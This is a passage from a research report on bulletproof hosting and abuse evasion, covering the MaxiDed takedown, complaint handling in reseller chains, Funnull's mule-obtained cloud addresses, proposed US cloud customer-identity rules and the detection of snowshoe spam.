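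If hosting companies had ended twice as many of the riskiest leases early, at the same point in the lease, the customer's expected loss would have risen from about $6 to $13. The extra $7 would probably not have deterred someone paying $174 for a server when an ordinary one costs $50. To deter these customers, hosting companies would have had to end leases much sooner as well as more often.

Stricter checks on new customers would have affected the merchants, who needed an account at each company they rented from. Passing a check costs the same whether the merchant then rents one server or 300, so the cost per server would be highest at the hundreds of providers that hosted only a few of a merchant's servers. This might have narrowed the merchants' choice of suppliers, but only if many companies tightened their checks at about the same time. The database has no record of what merchants paid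 hosting companies, so it cannot be used to estimate how much extra cost they could have absorbed.

The other option was to seize the platform, which ended MaxiDed. The researchers expected little lasting effect on the merchants, who may have lost the money MaxiDed owed them but could list their servers on another marketplace. The rented servers were in other companies' data centres, so the police seized the platform and its records but not most of the servers. Such an operation is also slow and hard to repeat. This one took arrests in at least two countries and more than two years of wiretapping.

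Other hosts kept operating after the seizure. Yalishanda, already a leading bulletproof host in 2017, was still selling 14 months after it, when Brian Krebs's news site KrebsOnSecurity (2019) wrote about him. The database stops at the takedown, so it can't show whether any of MaxiDed's customers went to him or whether prices rose elsewhere.

Dutch police have continued to use this approach. According to NL Times, they later seized about 250 physical servers from another self-described bulletproof host, taking thousands of virtual servers offline, but made no arrests. In May 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), Dutch authorities arrested the co-owners of two hosting companies that they linked to Russian cyberattacks. Arresting the operators and seizing their records matters more against a marketplace than against a host that keeps its customers on its own servers, where seizing the machines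 does the most immediate damage.

Noroozian and colleagues cite a study by Soska and Christin of 16 anonymous online marketplaces, which found that closing a market may achieve less than pursuing its main sellers, because those sellers can move to another market. Even their own customers could not see MaxiDed's two main sellers, but their names were in the database that the police seized. Noroozian and colleagues also suggest that a credible threat of prosecution could raise costs without a seizure, because MaxiDed advertised openly on the ordinary web and would have had to start hiding. They do not estimate how much hiding would have cost.

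## How reseller chains absorb complaints and move flagged customers

In two support tickets from MaxiDed's database, customers reported that a server had stopped responding and then learned that someone had complained about them. By then, each complaint had already reached both MaxiDed's staff and the hosting company that owned the server. In a chain like this, the companies that could stop the abuse know little about the customer, and the reseller who knows the customer earns money by keeping them online.

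### The path of a complaint

When a bank finds a phishing page on a server that a bulletproof host has rented from an ordinary provider, searching WHOIS for someone to write to can delay its complaint. *WHEREIS* (2026), a study of registration records, found an email contact for 99% of address blocks in the North American registry, 41% of IPv4 blocks in the European one and fewer than 30% of blocks in the African one. The gap may partly reflect how registries share data. When Alrwais and colleagues downloaded the directories in bulk in 2016, only the North American and Asia-Pacific registries included complete records, so a search for a single block may turn up a contact that the bulk copy lacks.

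If the provider has registered the reseller's block separately, the complaint may go straight to the reseller. More often the provider is the contact. Noroozian and colleagues checked 220 MaxiDed servers at 22 reputable providers, and only 24% were in a separately registered block. None of the records named MaxiDed.

The provider can switch off the server or null-route its address, so that its routers discard all traffic to that address. But it knows only the reseller or merchant who pays the bill, and it can't easily tell a phisher from a shop with a hacked website. If it rents out whole machines, it may also be unable to delete a single page.

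Providers often pass complaints on. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies about how they handle security reports. A report goes first to whoever owns the IP addresses, often a data centre or cloud company, which must forward it to the business renting them. One company that rented all its infrastructure received abuse reports only in this way. Another host said that many of its resellers did not let it touch their customers' sites. Each handover adds a delay, but the interviews don't give its length.

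The bulletproof reseller receives the complaint next and can warn the customer, move them or do nothing. The customer could remove the reported content at once but has less reason to than anyone else in the chain. MaxiDed's administrators forwarded complaints to customers, as an honest reseller would, so forwarding alone is weak evidence that a reseller is bulletproof. CISA and its partners report that bulletproof hosts often answer complaints from temporary email addresses, which makes it harder for the complainant to follow up.

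If the provider doesn't act either, the bank can turn to the provider's upstream network. The operator of that network doesn't know the reseller or the phisher, and can only block addresses or disconnect the provider. CISA and its partners suggest that internet service providers agree to block malicious ranges for a set period, such as 90 days, then ask for confirmation that the abusive customers have gone, and block the ranges again if nothing has changed. MaxiDed's riskiest customers typically rented for 31 days, so most would have left long before the 90 days were up. The block would mainly put pressure on the provider, whose addresses would lose value.

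### What happens to the server

A reseller's easiest response to a complaint is to ignore it. Alrwais and colleagues write that bulletproof hosts can ignore network administrators but may move a customer whose IP address Spamhaus lists.

Other responses appear in the MaxiDed tickets, which Noroozian and colleagues lightly edited for readability. In one, the hosting company had null-routed a customer's address. The administrator assigned a replacement and told the customer not to abuse it. The customer objected that the package allowed XRumer, a program that posts link spam to raise a site's search ranking. The administrator asked what had been running and, on hearing it was XRumer, told the customer to proceed. The customer then asked for a fresh operating system and admitted that the server had also hosted a botnet's command server and malware used for denial-of-service attacks. The administrator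 reinstalled the operating system.

The null-route briefly took the server offline, but the replacement address brought it back online, and the reinstallation removed the software that had probably caused the complaints. The hosting company could have mistaken the reinstalled server for a hacked machine that its owner had cleaned up.

In the other ticket, abuse complaints had taken a customer's server down. The customer protested that MaxiDed had known what the server was for, and the administrator offered to restore it for a $300 "abuse fee". That was about twice the median monthly price of a dedicated server that allowed abuse ($146), so renting another would have saved money unless the old server held something valuable.

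The researchers chose these tickets as illustrations. To protect the people in the tickets, they did not analyse the full set, so they can't say how often MaxiDed replaced an address or charged a fee. They also had no record of the live chats, where staff may have settled other complaints.

A reseller can also move the customer to a different provider by copying the site to a new server and pointing the domain's DNS record to that server's address. Visitors use the same domain name and may notice nothing. The old provider can close the complaint because the page is no longer on its network, and the blocklist now contains an address the customer no longer uses.

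Alrwais and colleagues became customers of bulletproof hosts, and in three cases the hosts moved them to other address blocks after their addresses landed on blocklists. The researchers also found that when a provider blocked the holder of a suspicious address block, the holder registered with another provider, often with similar contact details. They could link the old and new registrations by comparing those details, but the new provider would have had to make the same comparison to notice.

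### What moving achieves

To measure such moves on a larger scale, Alrwais and colleagues used passive DNS, which shows where each name pointed over time, to find names that had appeared in more than one of the roughly 39,000 blocks their classifier flagged as malicious. In the data they had processed so far, 1.6 million names had moved. On average, these names had been in three flagged blocks and had lived for 6.7 months, or a little over two months per block. The count included names down to the third level, so a.example.com and b.example.com would count separately, and one customer could own thousands of names.

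Five of the names they identified had each been through ten blocks, the most they observed. Four lasted between seven months and a year, while the fifth, linked to trade in stolen card details, lasted only 1.3 months.

These lifetimes do not prove that moving kept the names alive. The researchers could count a name as having moved only if it survived long enough to appear in a second block, which excludes names that disappeared quickly. Some 88% of the 260 million names in the flagged blocks lasted one day on average, but many of those were probably disposable from the start. A fair test would compare names that moved with names that stayed after similar complaints, which the paper does not do. The flagged blocks probably include some innocent ones, and ordinary customers also change hosts.

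The researchers then looked for names that moved together, which might reveal a reseller moving its whole clientele. They linked two blocks if more than half the names in one had moved to the other, and grouped the linked blocks into 592 clusters. The largest covered 35 blocks in three ASes between January 2011 and May 2016 and contained 841 names, most of them used for command servers. A blocklist that covered only the current block would have needed repeated updates.

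Another group passed through 33 blocks in a single AS. A provider comparing its own DNS and customer records would have had a better chance than an outsider of spotting it. But a group might not consist of a bulletproof host's customers. In two cases all the names followed one pattern, and the researchers thought these more likely belonged to a private customer of the provider.

### How providers respond

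Recent evidence suggests that many providers don't answer abuse reports. In *ReDence* (2026), researchers used a detection system to find 4,042 scam websites and reported them to the 71 providers that hosted them. Twenty-seven providers (38%) did not reply, and 18 (25%) only acknowledged the report. The other 26 confirmed that the reports had helped them take down 583 sites, about 14%. The true share may be higher, because providers that did not reply may have removed sites too. The researchers also point out that scam sites sometimes go offline for unrelated reasons.

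*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) addresses that problem with a control group. In December 2022, the researchers sent 1,522 emails reporting PDF files that lure readers into clicking malicious links. Over 30 days, recipients removed significantly more of the reported files than disappeared from the unreported control group. So complaints do lead to removals, at least where the recipient, unlike a bulletproof reseller, has no stake in the abuse.

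The sender's reputation seems to matter less than one might expect. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (2016) describes a randomised experiment in which three senders with different reputations reported infected websites. It found no evidence that a better reputation improved cleanup. The few hosting companies that opened the researchers' advice page were much more likely to clean up, though they may already have been more diligent. The hosts that Stivala and colleagues interviewed trusted established security companies, but they cared most about evidence such as logs and would consider a well-documented report from anyone.

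There is less evidence on how quickly providers act. In MaxiDed's records, early shutdowns of its riskiest servers typically came around day 25 of a 31-day lease. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different sets of leases. It also counts from the day the customer rented the server, not from the complaint, so the provider may have acted within hours of a complaint that arrived on day 24.

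Hosting companies have understandable reasons for being slow to act on complaints. Several of those interviewed received a lot of spam in their abuse mailboxes, along with unsupported claims and requests for payment from self-described security researchers. One operator worked in a unit of about 50 people that served hundreds of thousands of customers. Low prices leave little money for investigating each report, and hiring more staff would mean raising prices in a market where customers look for the cheapest offer.

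Hosting companies also deal with many customers who are victims. The interviewees blamed much of the abuse in shared hosting, where many sites run on one server, on outdated software and stolen passwords. Cutting off a server to stop a phishing page on a hacked shop's site would also take down the shop and perhaps other sites on the server. CISA and its partners also recommend that networks set up a process for people who believe a filter has blocked them by mistake.

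Almost all the interviewees said they would remove active phishing, malware or illegal content and notify the customer. These are their own accounts, and companies that agree to an interview about abuse may be more careful than average. For less clear-cut problems, they usually forwarded the report and left the customer to fix it. That is fair to a shop that has been hacked, but it also warns a bulletproof reseller in time to move its customer.

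### What the law requires

*Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, a survey of the field, found that private companies take most action against abuse voluntarily. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act has made part of it compulsory. Since February 2024, all hosting services, including small ones, have had to give people an electronic way to report illegal content. A full notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, and includes the sender's name and email address and a statement of good faith. The host must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and careful way, and tell the sender the result, but the Act sets no deadline in hours or days. If the host removes the content, it usually has to give the customer its reasons.

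A notice can also affect the host's liability. If a diligent host could tell from the notice that the content is illegal, without detailed legal analysis, the law treats the host as knowing about it, and the host must act promptly to keep its exemption. A notice about a copy of a bank's login page would usually meet this test. A log showing that an address controls a botnet may be harder to fit into these rules, because a notice has to identify specific stored information.

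The notice rules do not apply to an upstream network that only carries traffic. Its exemption doesn't depend on what it knows, although a court or authority can still order it to act. Its response to a complaint therefore depends mostly on its contracts with the provider and its concern for its reputation.

The provider and the reseller can both count as hosts of the same page, and no article of the Act divides the work between them. Its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, recommend that requests generally go to the company with the technical and operational ability to act against the specific content. That is often the reseller, which can delete one page where the provider might have to shut down a whole machine. But a bulletproof reseller is the company least willing to act on a notice, so the bank would do better to notify both. Once the provider has a clear notice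 of its own, forwarding it to the reseller may not be enough to keep its exemption from liability.

The Act also does little about repeat offenders on rented servers. It requires online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, but this rule does not cover ordinary web hosting. A provider can remove one phishing page after another without any duty under the Act to close the reseller's account. If the reseller moves the page to a second provider, that company has received no notice and may not know about the page, so the bank has to send a new one.

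## Cloud accounts obtained by fraud or purchase

A bulletproof host needs an account at every company it moves customers to. MaxiDed's merchants paid for theirs, but at the largest clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, some hosts use accounts obtained by fraud and never pay for them. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked the industry what cloud companies collect from new customers. According to the responses summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), companies did not collect a uniform set of data, but they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

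### Where the accounts come from

Criminals can open an account with stolen card details, or open many accounts to collect the free credit that cloud providers offer new customers. They also take over honest customers' accounts or buy accounts that someone else has opened. These methods overlap, since a seller may have used stolen cards to open the accounts.

Only the cloud company can see how an account was opened, so outsiders can count the addresses that criminals use but not the accounts behind them. After a large case of abuse in 2025, a researcher who had worked on it told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that Amazon declined to say whether the accounts were hijacked, opened with stolen cards or obtained in some other way.

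Better figures are available for the related market in AI service accounts. Operators run relay servers that pool these accounts and let many people share them, mainly so that users in China can reach American AI models that are closed to them. The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). The leading relay program's web page lists 26 commercial sponsors, two of which sell AI accounts. Team Cymru believes the sellers get these accounts by exploiting promotional offers and possibly by stealing credentials.

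The relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them. Team Cymru's figures show strong demand for accounts in other people's names. They do not show how many cloud accounts are on sale, because Team Cymru counted relays rather than accounts, and an account with an AI service does not let its holder rent servers.

### Funnull's rented addresses

Amazon would not explain the case of Funnull, a content delivery network (CDN). A CDN relays a website to each visitor from a nearby server, and shops and news sites use one to load faster. Funnull's customers ran gambling sites, phishing pages that copied luxury brands, and fake trading platforms for "pig butchering", a fraud in which someone befriends victims online, coaches them into investing and then keeps their money. Before 2022, Funnull was a Philippines-based CDN called Anjie. Anjie's former owner wrote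 that "villains" had persuaded the family to sell the company, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

The security company Silent Push first described Funnull's use of Amazon and Microsoft cloud services in October 2024. In *Infrastructure Laundering*, published in January 2025, it counted over 1,200 Amazon IP addresses and nearly 200 Microsoft ones that Funnull had rented and mapped to its customers' sites. Amazon and Microsoft had taken down nearly all of them by then, but Funnull was acquiring new ones every few weeks.

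The mapping relied on aliases in DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses. A customer's domain was an alias for a name that Funnull controlled, which led to a second Funnull name and then to the rented addresses. When a cloud company switched off an address, Funnull could change its own records without touching the customer's domain. One fake trading site that used the logo of CME Group, an American exchange company, stayed up for more than two years this way. In the autumn of 2024, Silent Push found more than 200,000 hostnames behind the network. A program had generated over 95% of them.

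Silent Push called this practice infrastructure laundering, because a scam site looks more respectable at an address that belongs to a well-known Western company. It distinguished the practice from bulletproof hosting because the operator expects takedowns and survives by getting new accounts faster than cloud providers close the old ones. Agile bulletproof hosts expect takedowns too, so the distinction mainly separates Funnull from older networks such as CyberBunker. Unlike most agile hosts, Funnull apparently got its accounts by fraud.

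According to Silent Push, most of the cloud addresses lasted a few weeks at most and some only days. Its other figures suggest that a minority lasted much longer. In a snapshot from December 2024, Funnull had 438 addresses, of which nearly 40%, or about 175, were at Amazon or Microsoft. The number of addresses a network goes through depends on how many it has in use and how long each one lasts:

total addresses used = (addresses in use × length of period) / average lifetime

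Silent Push had been tracking Funnull's Amazon addresses for nearly two years. If Funnull had kept 175 cloud addresses in use for all 104 weeks, with each lasting three weeks, it would have gone through about 6,000 of them, not 1,400. Funnull may have had fewer in use for most of that time, or Silent Push may have missed many. Later reports also confirmed that some addresses lasted for months, and a few of those would raise the average lifetime considerably.

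### Why the bans lagged

Amazon and Microsoft were closing IP addresses throughout this period, but each address seemed to belong to a different customer. Silent Push believes that Funnull used "IP mules", people who set up or acquire accounts and rent addresses without revealing whom they are for, so closing one mule's account did not identify the next.

Funnull's DNS aliases led to all of the addresses, so anyone who looked up three of its domain names received the current list. A cloud company could have compared that list with its own addresses every day, but it would have needed to know the names first, because the records belonged to Funnull. The companies told Silent Push that the complexity of the DNS arrangement had left gaps in what they could see.

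That excuse is reasonable for the period before October 2024 but weaker afterwards, because Silent Push had by then published a long analysis of the network. In January 2025 its researchers found dozens of the same Amazon and Microsoft addresses still forwarding Funnull's traffic. Zach Edwards, one of the researchers, told KrebsOnSecurity he was surprised that Amazon could take down more than 1,200 addresses without connecting them to one CDN.

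In a statement that Silent Push published with its report, Amazon said it had known about the activity and had been suspending the accounts before it saw a draft, which led it to suspend more. It denied profiting from the abuse, saying the culprits used fraud to acquire infrastructure "for which it never actually pays". It also complained that Silent Push had not used its abuse reporting channels, so it first heard of the findings from a journalist.

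The unpaid bills are a good answer to the charge that Amazon profited from Funnull, although only Amazon can verify them. They don't explain why the same network kept getting new addresses. The US Treasury later described Funnull as purchasing addresses in bulk from major cloud companies worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's account unless Funnull paid other companies or the Treasury used "purchasing" loosely. Microsoft said it enforces its policies when it detects violations, but did not explain how Funnull had obtained its addresses.

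Amazon also rejected the word "laundering" and argued that blocking a cloud address is no harder than blocking any other. That is true for an address that serves only Funnull. But Richard Hummel of the network security company NETSCOUT told KrebsOnSecurity that a single cloud address can host thousands of domains, so blocking one may cut off uninvolved sites. Funnull could also replace a blocked address within weeks.

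### Sanctions and the network's response

On 29 May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and Liu Lizhi, a Chinese national it described as an administrator of the company. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* links Funnull to most of the virtual currency investment scam websites reported to the FBI. American victims of these sites reported losing over $200 million, an average of more than $150,000 each, which implies roughly 1,300 people. The Treasury thinks the true losses were higher because many victims never report the crime. An FBI alert connected more than 332,000 domains to over 500 of Funnull's aliases, according to SC Media's *Major romance baiting scam facilitator subjected to US sanctions*.

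The sanctions prohibit American companies from doing business with Funnull, and the Treasury can fine even a company that does so unknowingly. In principle this covers a cloud provider that rents a server to one of Funnull's mules. Mark Rasch, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the risk to technology companies depends on how willing the Treasury is to enforce the rules.

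KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that on the day of the announcement, Silent Push no longer saw any Microsoft addresses in Funnull's network. Amazon addresses were still there, including one that seemed to date from 2023. Amazon said it had stopped "hundreds of attempts" by the group that year and was looking into the latest information.

A month later, Liu still had accounts at Facebook, PayPal, GitHub and X, some of them under nicknames that the Treasury had listed. LinkedIn deleted his profile within hours of a question from KrebsOnSecurity, and Facebook's owner, Meta, also removed his accounts. GitHub said it locks the accounts of sanctioned people but may leave their public code available. Rasch thought banks were much better at screening for sanctioned customers than companies whose services people can join with a click. Since companies missed Liu even under listed names, screening against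 the list would do little to find his mules.

According to Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026), the network behind Funnull had dropped that name by April 2026 but still used accounts at Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, which it got through mules. It sold its services through front companies. One of these, Bole CDN, claimed to have served 10,000 clients since 2015, but its domain dated from March 2025. Many of the network's sites now blocked visitors from the United States, and it was expanding in Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian markets.

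It had also replaced nine stable routing domains with more than 175 randomly named ones. A cloud company that checked only the three names published in January 2025 would now miss most of the network. Silent Push offers a tool for tracing such chains, so it has a commercial interest in showing how hard they are to follow. Other researchers can check the records in public DNS data.

One Amazon address stayed mapped to the network for seven consecutive months in 2025 and another for five. Mappings through one of the newer routing domains lasted only about a month, which may mean that Amazon had become quicker to act. Microsoft addresses were back between June and November 2025. Cloudflare addresses stayed mapped to one domain for over 14 months, but they appeared because Cloudflare handled the domain's DNS, so they are weaker evidence of rented servers. Silent Push gives no new total to compare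 with the 1,400 addresses of January 2025. The sanctions did not end the network's access to the clouds, but they may have reduced it.

It is also uncertain who was behind Funnull. In 2024 it bought the domain from which many websites loaded a piece of code called Polyfill, and altered the code to redirect visitors to gambling and scam sites. The change affected more than 100,000 sites. Hudson Rock, a company that studies password-stealing malware, later analysed data from an infected computer and linked the operator of that attack to North Korea. SecurityWeek reports that, on this evidence, Funnull was probably just a "corporate front". The claim comes from Hudson Rock alone, but if it is right, the sanctions on Funnull and Liu named only part of the operation.

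### Who pays for a disposable account

When a criminal pays for a cloud account with a stolen card, the cardholder can dispute the charge, and the cloud company normally bears the loss. The company also bears the cost of free credit given to fake customers. When a criminal hijacks an account, the account's owner gets the bill and has to persuade the company to cancel the charges. Large cloud companies usually bill monthly for past use, so an account that lasts three weeks may be closed before the first bill is due.

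MaxiDed's customers paid in advance and risked losing the rest of the rent. The user of a fraudulent account risks only what it cost to get the account:

cost per server per day = price of account / (number of servers × days until closure)

MaxiDed's riskiest customers paid about $5.61 a day. Someone who bought a cloud account and ran one server on it for 14 days would pay less per day than that if the account cost less than about $79. If the cloud provider closed the account after two days, it would have to cost less than about $11. Both figures would be ten times as high for an account with ten servers. Silent Push does not report what Funnull's accounts cost, so these figures are only thresholds, but a buyer can sensibly pay less for an account that will be closed sooner.

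Closing accounts faster does less to stop attacks that need little time. Hummel considers NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic, adept at cycling through cloud accounts. Even if such a group can use an account for only an hour, he told KrebsOnSecurity, "they've already done their damage". A pig-butchering site, by contrast, has to stay reachable while scammers work on a victim, so it needs a steady supply of accounts.

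Amazon told Krebs it has every reason to police its network because it loses money on these accounts, but the loss may be small. If each of the 1,200 Amazon addresses had been on its own server for a full month at $50, the median price of an ordinary package at MaxiDed, the unpaid bill would have been $60,000. Larger machines or heavy traffic would have cost more. Victims reported losing $200 million. If only 1% of that involved sites at Amazon addresses, it would be $2 million, more than 30 times the unpaid bill.

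A cloud company's own losses justify much less effort to prevent abuse than the harm to victims would. Tighter controls also mean honest customers face more questions when they sign up and sometimes lose a working account by mistake. Amazon's reputation, the risk of sanctions penalties and pressure from researchers give it further reasons to act, but none of these can be expressed as a cost per account.

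Governments can add to that pressure by sharing information. At an event organised with US authorities in June 2026, private companies voluntarily interrupted millions of social media, email and internet access accounts that Southeast Asian scam groups had used, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026). Accounts of these kinds are not used to rent servers, but sharing information about cloud accounts in a similar way might let companies learn from each other's closures.

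### The US proposal to identify customers

The US government has considered making cloud companies identify their customers. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose such a rule. An October 2023 order on AI extended the planned rule to foreign resellers and the training of large AI models. The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024, giving two reasons that apply directly to agile bulletproof hosting: criminals can quickly move to replacement servers at another American cloud after an attack, and foreign resellers may not record who their customers are.

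Under the proposal, American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, along with American and foreign resellers, would have to determine which customers are foreign and verify those customers' identities. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that the checks would extend to anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it, a measure aimed at shell companies. The commerce secretary could also restrict or ban accounts for foreign persons with a pattern of abuse, or for a country where many people abuse American clouds. A company could apply for an exemption if its own programme for deterring abuse was good enough.

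The rule was still a proposal in the latest evidence available. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a text collected in March 2025. The rule is also missing from the department's 2025 agenda as summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, though that summary covers only rules on international trade. In January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the parts about AI training, but left his own 2021 order in place. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a separate rule on AI chips that the department issued in November 2026, which includes customer checks for large-scale remote access.

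Few other countries have a comparable rule for general cloud services. The law firm Crowell & Moring, quoted in KrebsOnSecurity, called the proposal's cross-border data collection "unprecedented" in cloud computing and noted that US allies had not announced similar requirements. In 2022, however, India's computer emergency response team ordered data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to record customers' validated names and addresses and keep them for five years.

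### Objections to identity checks

Most companies that commented on the American plan in 2021 expected compliance to be expensive. According to i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the burden would be heaviest for small hosts, which have fewer customers to share the cost of a verification system, and most members of the industry's trade group are small or medium-sized businesses. The department says it took companies' size and risk into account. Some commenters in 2024 also feared that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks, as Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports. Abusive customers could move as well. In December 2024, about 60% of Funnull's addresses were at companies other than Amazon and Microsoft, many of them Asian hosts that an American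 rule might not reach.

Privacy groups object to the proposed record-keeping. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) supports the aim of tracking criminals, but its *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* points out that a company can't tell foreign customers from American ones without asking both for documents. The company would have to keep foreign customers' contact and payment details for long periods, along with the IP address and time of every access to the account. CDT argues that keeping these records may conflict with EU data protection law. It also argues that the proposal's reports on AI training would force companies to disclose information that the US Stored Communications Act protects unless the government has a subpoena or other legal process.

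The access records that CDT wants to limit would probably have helped more against Funnull than any other part of the proposal. If one person controls 20 mules' accounts, each name may pass a check, but several accounts may share an address or payment method. Large cloud providers presumably keep much of this data already, so the rule would make more difference at small hosts and resellers that don't.

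The third objection is that criminals will get past the checks. Some commenters told the department in 2021 that malicious actors were savvy enough to avoid identity verification. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the goal but expected the measures to be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). First VPN, which rented servers to ransomware groups, is an example. The U.S. Treasury accuses its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, of using false identities to buy infrastructure from companies that might otherwise have refused him because of earlier abuse complaints (*Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*, July 2026). First VPN had advertised on criminal forums since 2014, and European police took it down only in May 2026.

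The same case suggests that refusals have some effect, since Rashevskyi would not have needed false names if every company had been willing to serve him. How much a check achieves depends on where the account comes from. Requiring proof of identity would make it much harder to collect free credit repeatedly, because each new account would need another identity. It would also stop some people who have a stolen card number but no matching document. It would not stop a mule who signs up under a real name, or someone who hijacks the account of a customer the company has already verified.

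## Snowshoe spam and spreading abuse thinly

In snowshoe spam, the sender spreads a mailing over many addresses, domains and providers so that each carries only a little of it, as a snowshoe spreads a walker's weight. This can keep each address below the volume at which spam filters react.

### Counting by address and by block

Suppose a mail company blocks any IP address that sends it more than 1,000 messages a day. A sender who spreads one million messages over 4,096 addresses in a day sends about 244 from each, well below the limit. But those addresses fill sixteen /24 blocks, each sending 62,500 messages, so a filter that counts messages by block would detect the mailing.

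If the sender rents smaller pieces of more blocks, the count per block falls too. The table shows the same million messages sent from 4,096 addresses arranged in four ways.

| Sender's addresses in each /24 | Blocks used | Messages per address | Messages per block | Other people's addresses in those blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 244 | 62,500 | 0 |
| 64 | 64 | 244 | 15,625 | 12,288 |
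| 16 | 256 | 244 | 3,906 | 61,440 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 244 | 244 | 1,044,480 |

Counting abuse by address block works best against a sender who rents whole blocks. It catches less when the sender spreads abuse more thinly, and blocking whole /24s then harms more uninvolved people.

A high count doesn't prove spam either, because an honest newsletter company may also use a whole block of IP addresses. Spamhaus' *Two month "snowshoe" trek results* (2009) says snowshoe mail looked like legitimate bulk mail at first glance, but it also went to spamtraps, which are email addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. The senders' blocks usually had no registration of their own or belonged to small companies that nobody at Spamhaus had heard of.

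### Spamhaus's list

The name "snowshoe spam" was in use by February 2009, when Spamhaus' *A Snowshoe Winter* (2009) described the practice as many years old but perfected by a few American spammers during 2008. Snowshoe senders then made 20–30% of all connections at typical mail servers, second only to botnets. A writer on CircleID (2014), who worked on spam filtering at a large mailbox provider in 2009, recalled that within minutes of blocking a domain or address, "it seemed like five more were put in use".

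The server that produced the spam was on another network and sent it through a tunnel to the rented addresses, which served only as outlets, so a sender who lost one range could quickly switch to another. Spamhaus asked providers that found a snowshoe customer to check where the tunnelled traffic came from before cutting the customer off. It also warned them about the "customer of a customer" excuse, which snowshoe senders used to dissuade providers from acting far enough up the reseller chain.

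In October 2009 Spamhaus launched a list for snowshoe spam, the Composite Snow-Shoe (CSS). Software adds single addresses to it and removes each one a few days after that address and its near neighbours stop sending. Spamhaus staff continued to list whole ranges by hand. After two months, Spamhaus reported that the CSS had more than doubled the effectiveness of its main blocklist, and that many providers had ended their contracts with listed senders. Spamhaus based these results on its own testing and gave no detailed figures.

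The list did not end the practice. Kerner's *Snowshow Spam on the Rise* reports Cisco's estimate that snowshoe spam grew from 7% of all spam in November 2013 to 15% in April 2014. The 2009 figure isn't comparable because it measured connections and included legitimate mail.

### Finding the domains from their DNS records

Snowshoe senders also need domains that look respectable. Many receiving mail servers check a domain's Sender Policy Framework (SPF) record, a DNS entry that lists the servers allowed to send its mail. Mail from a domain without one is more likely to end up in the spam folder, so spammers publish SPF records too. But a domain that sends from many servers tends to have more or longer DNS records than usual, and anyone can look them up.

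Van der Toorn, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues used this in *Melting the Snow* (2018) to look for snowshoe domains without waiting for them to send mail. Their data came from OpenINTEL, which queries more than 60% of all registered domains every day. They first selected the domains with the most or longest records, which gave about 2,700 a day at the strictest setting and 57,000 at the loosest. They then trained a classifier on 35 features, such as the number of addresses and mail servers. They used domains on existing blocklists as examples of spam and domains from a list of popular websites as harmless examples.

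The researchers chose the classifier with the highest precision, because losing an important email is worse than receiving spam. On their evaluation data, it caught 6,688 of 14,530 spam domains (46%) and wrongly flagged 110 of 10,851 other domains (1%). An alternative classifier caught 92% of the spam domains but wrongly flagged 19% of the others.

Between 24 May and 5 September 2017, the system flagged 35,004 domains, 93% of which appeared on an existing blocklist at some point. Some of this overlap was built in because the classifier was trained on the same blocklists, so how early the system flagged domains is a better measure of its value. It added little for the 88% or so that were already on a blocklist or joined one within two days. It flagged 1,972 domains (5.6%) at least two days before they were blocklisted, including 949 at least 60 days before.

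The longest lead was 104 days, the length of the study, so a longer one could not have appeared. The leads show how far the system was ahead of the blocklists, but some domains may have sent spam before it flagged them. The remaining 2,327 domains had not appeared on a blocklist, and could be false alarms or spam domains that the blocklists had missed.

SURFnet, which filters mail for most of its member universities and colleges in the Netherlands, tried the results for three months. Its filter adds up points for each message and marks it as spam at five. Only 130 of the flagged domains appeared in SURFnet's mail. The researchers found 1,135 messages that scored below five and contained a flagged domain not yet on any blocklist. Two extra points for a flagged domain would have marked 52% of these messages as spam, or about six or seven a day. The researchers couldn't read the messages for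 privacy reasons, so they could not confirm that all of them were spam. SURFnet still decided to adopt the system with a score of two, because these messages had been reaching people's inboxes.

A later method looks for links between domains. Fernandez, Korczyński and Duda (2022), in *Early Detection of Spam Domains with Passive DNS and SPF*, studied spam domains of all kinds, using four months of passive DNS data on newly registered names. They connected each domain to the servers and address ranges that its SPF record allowed, and gave each of these a score:

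toxicity = domains flagged as spam / all domains that allow this server or range

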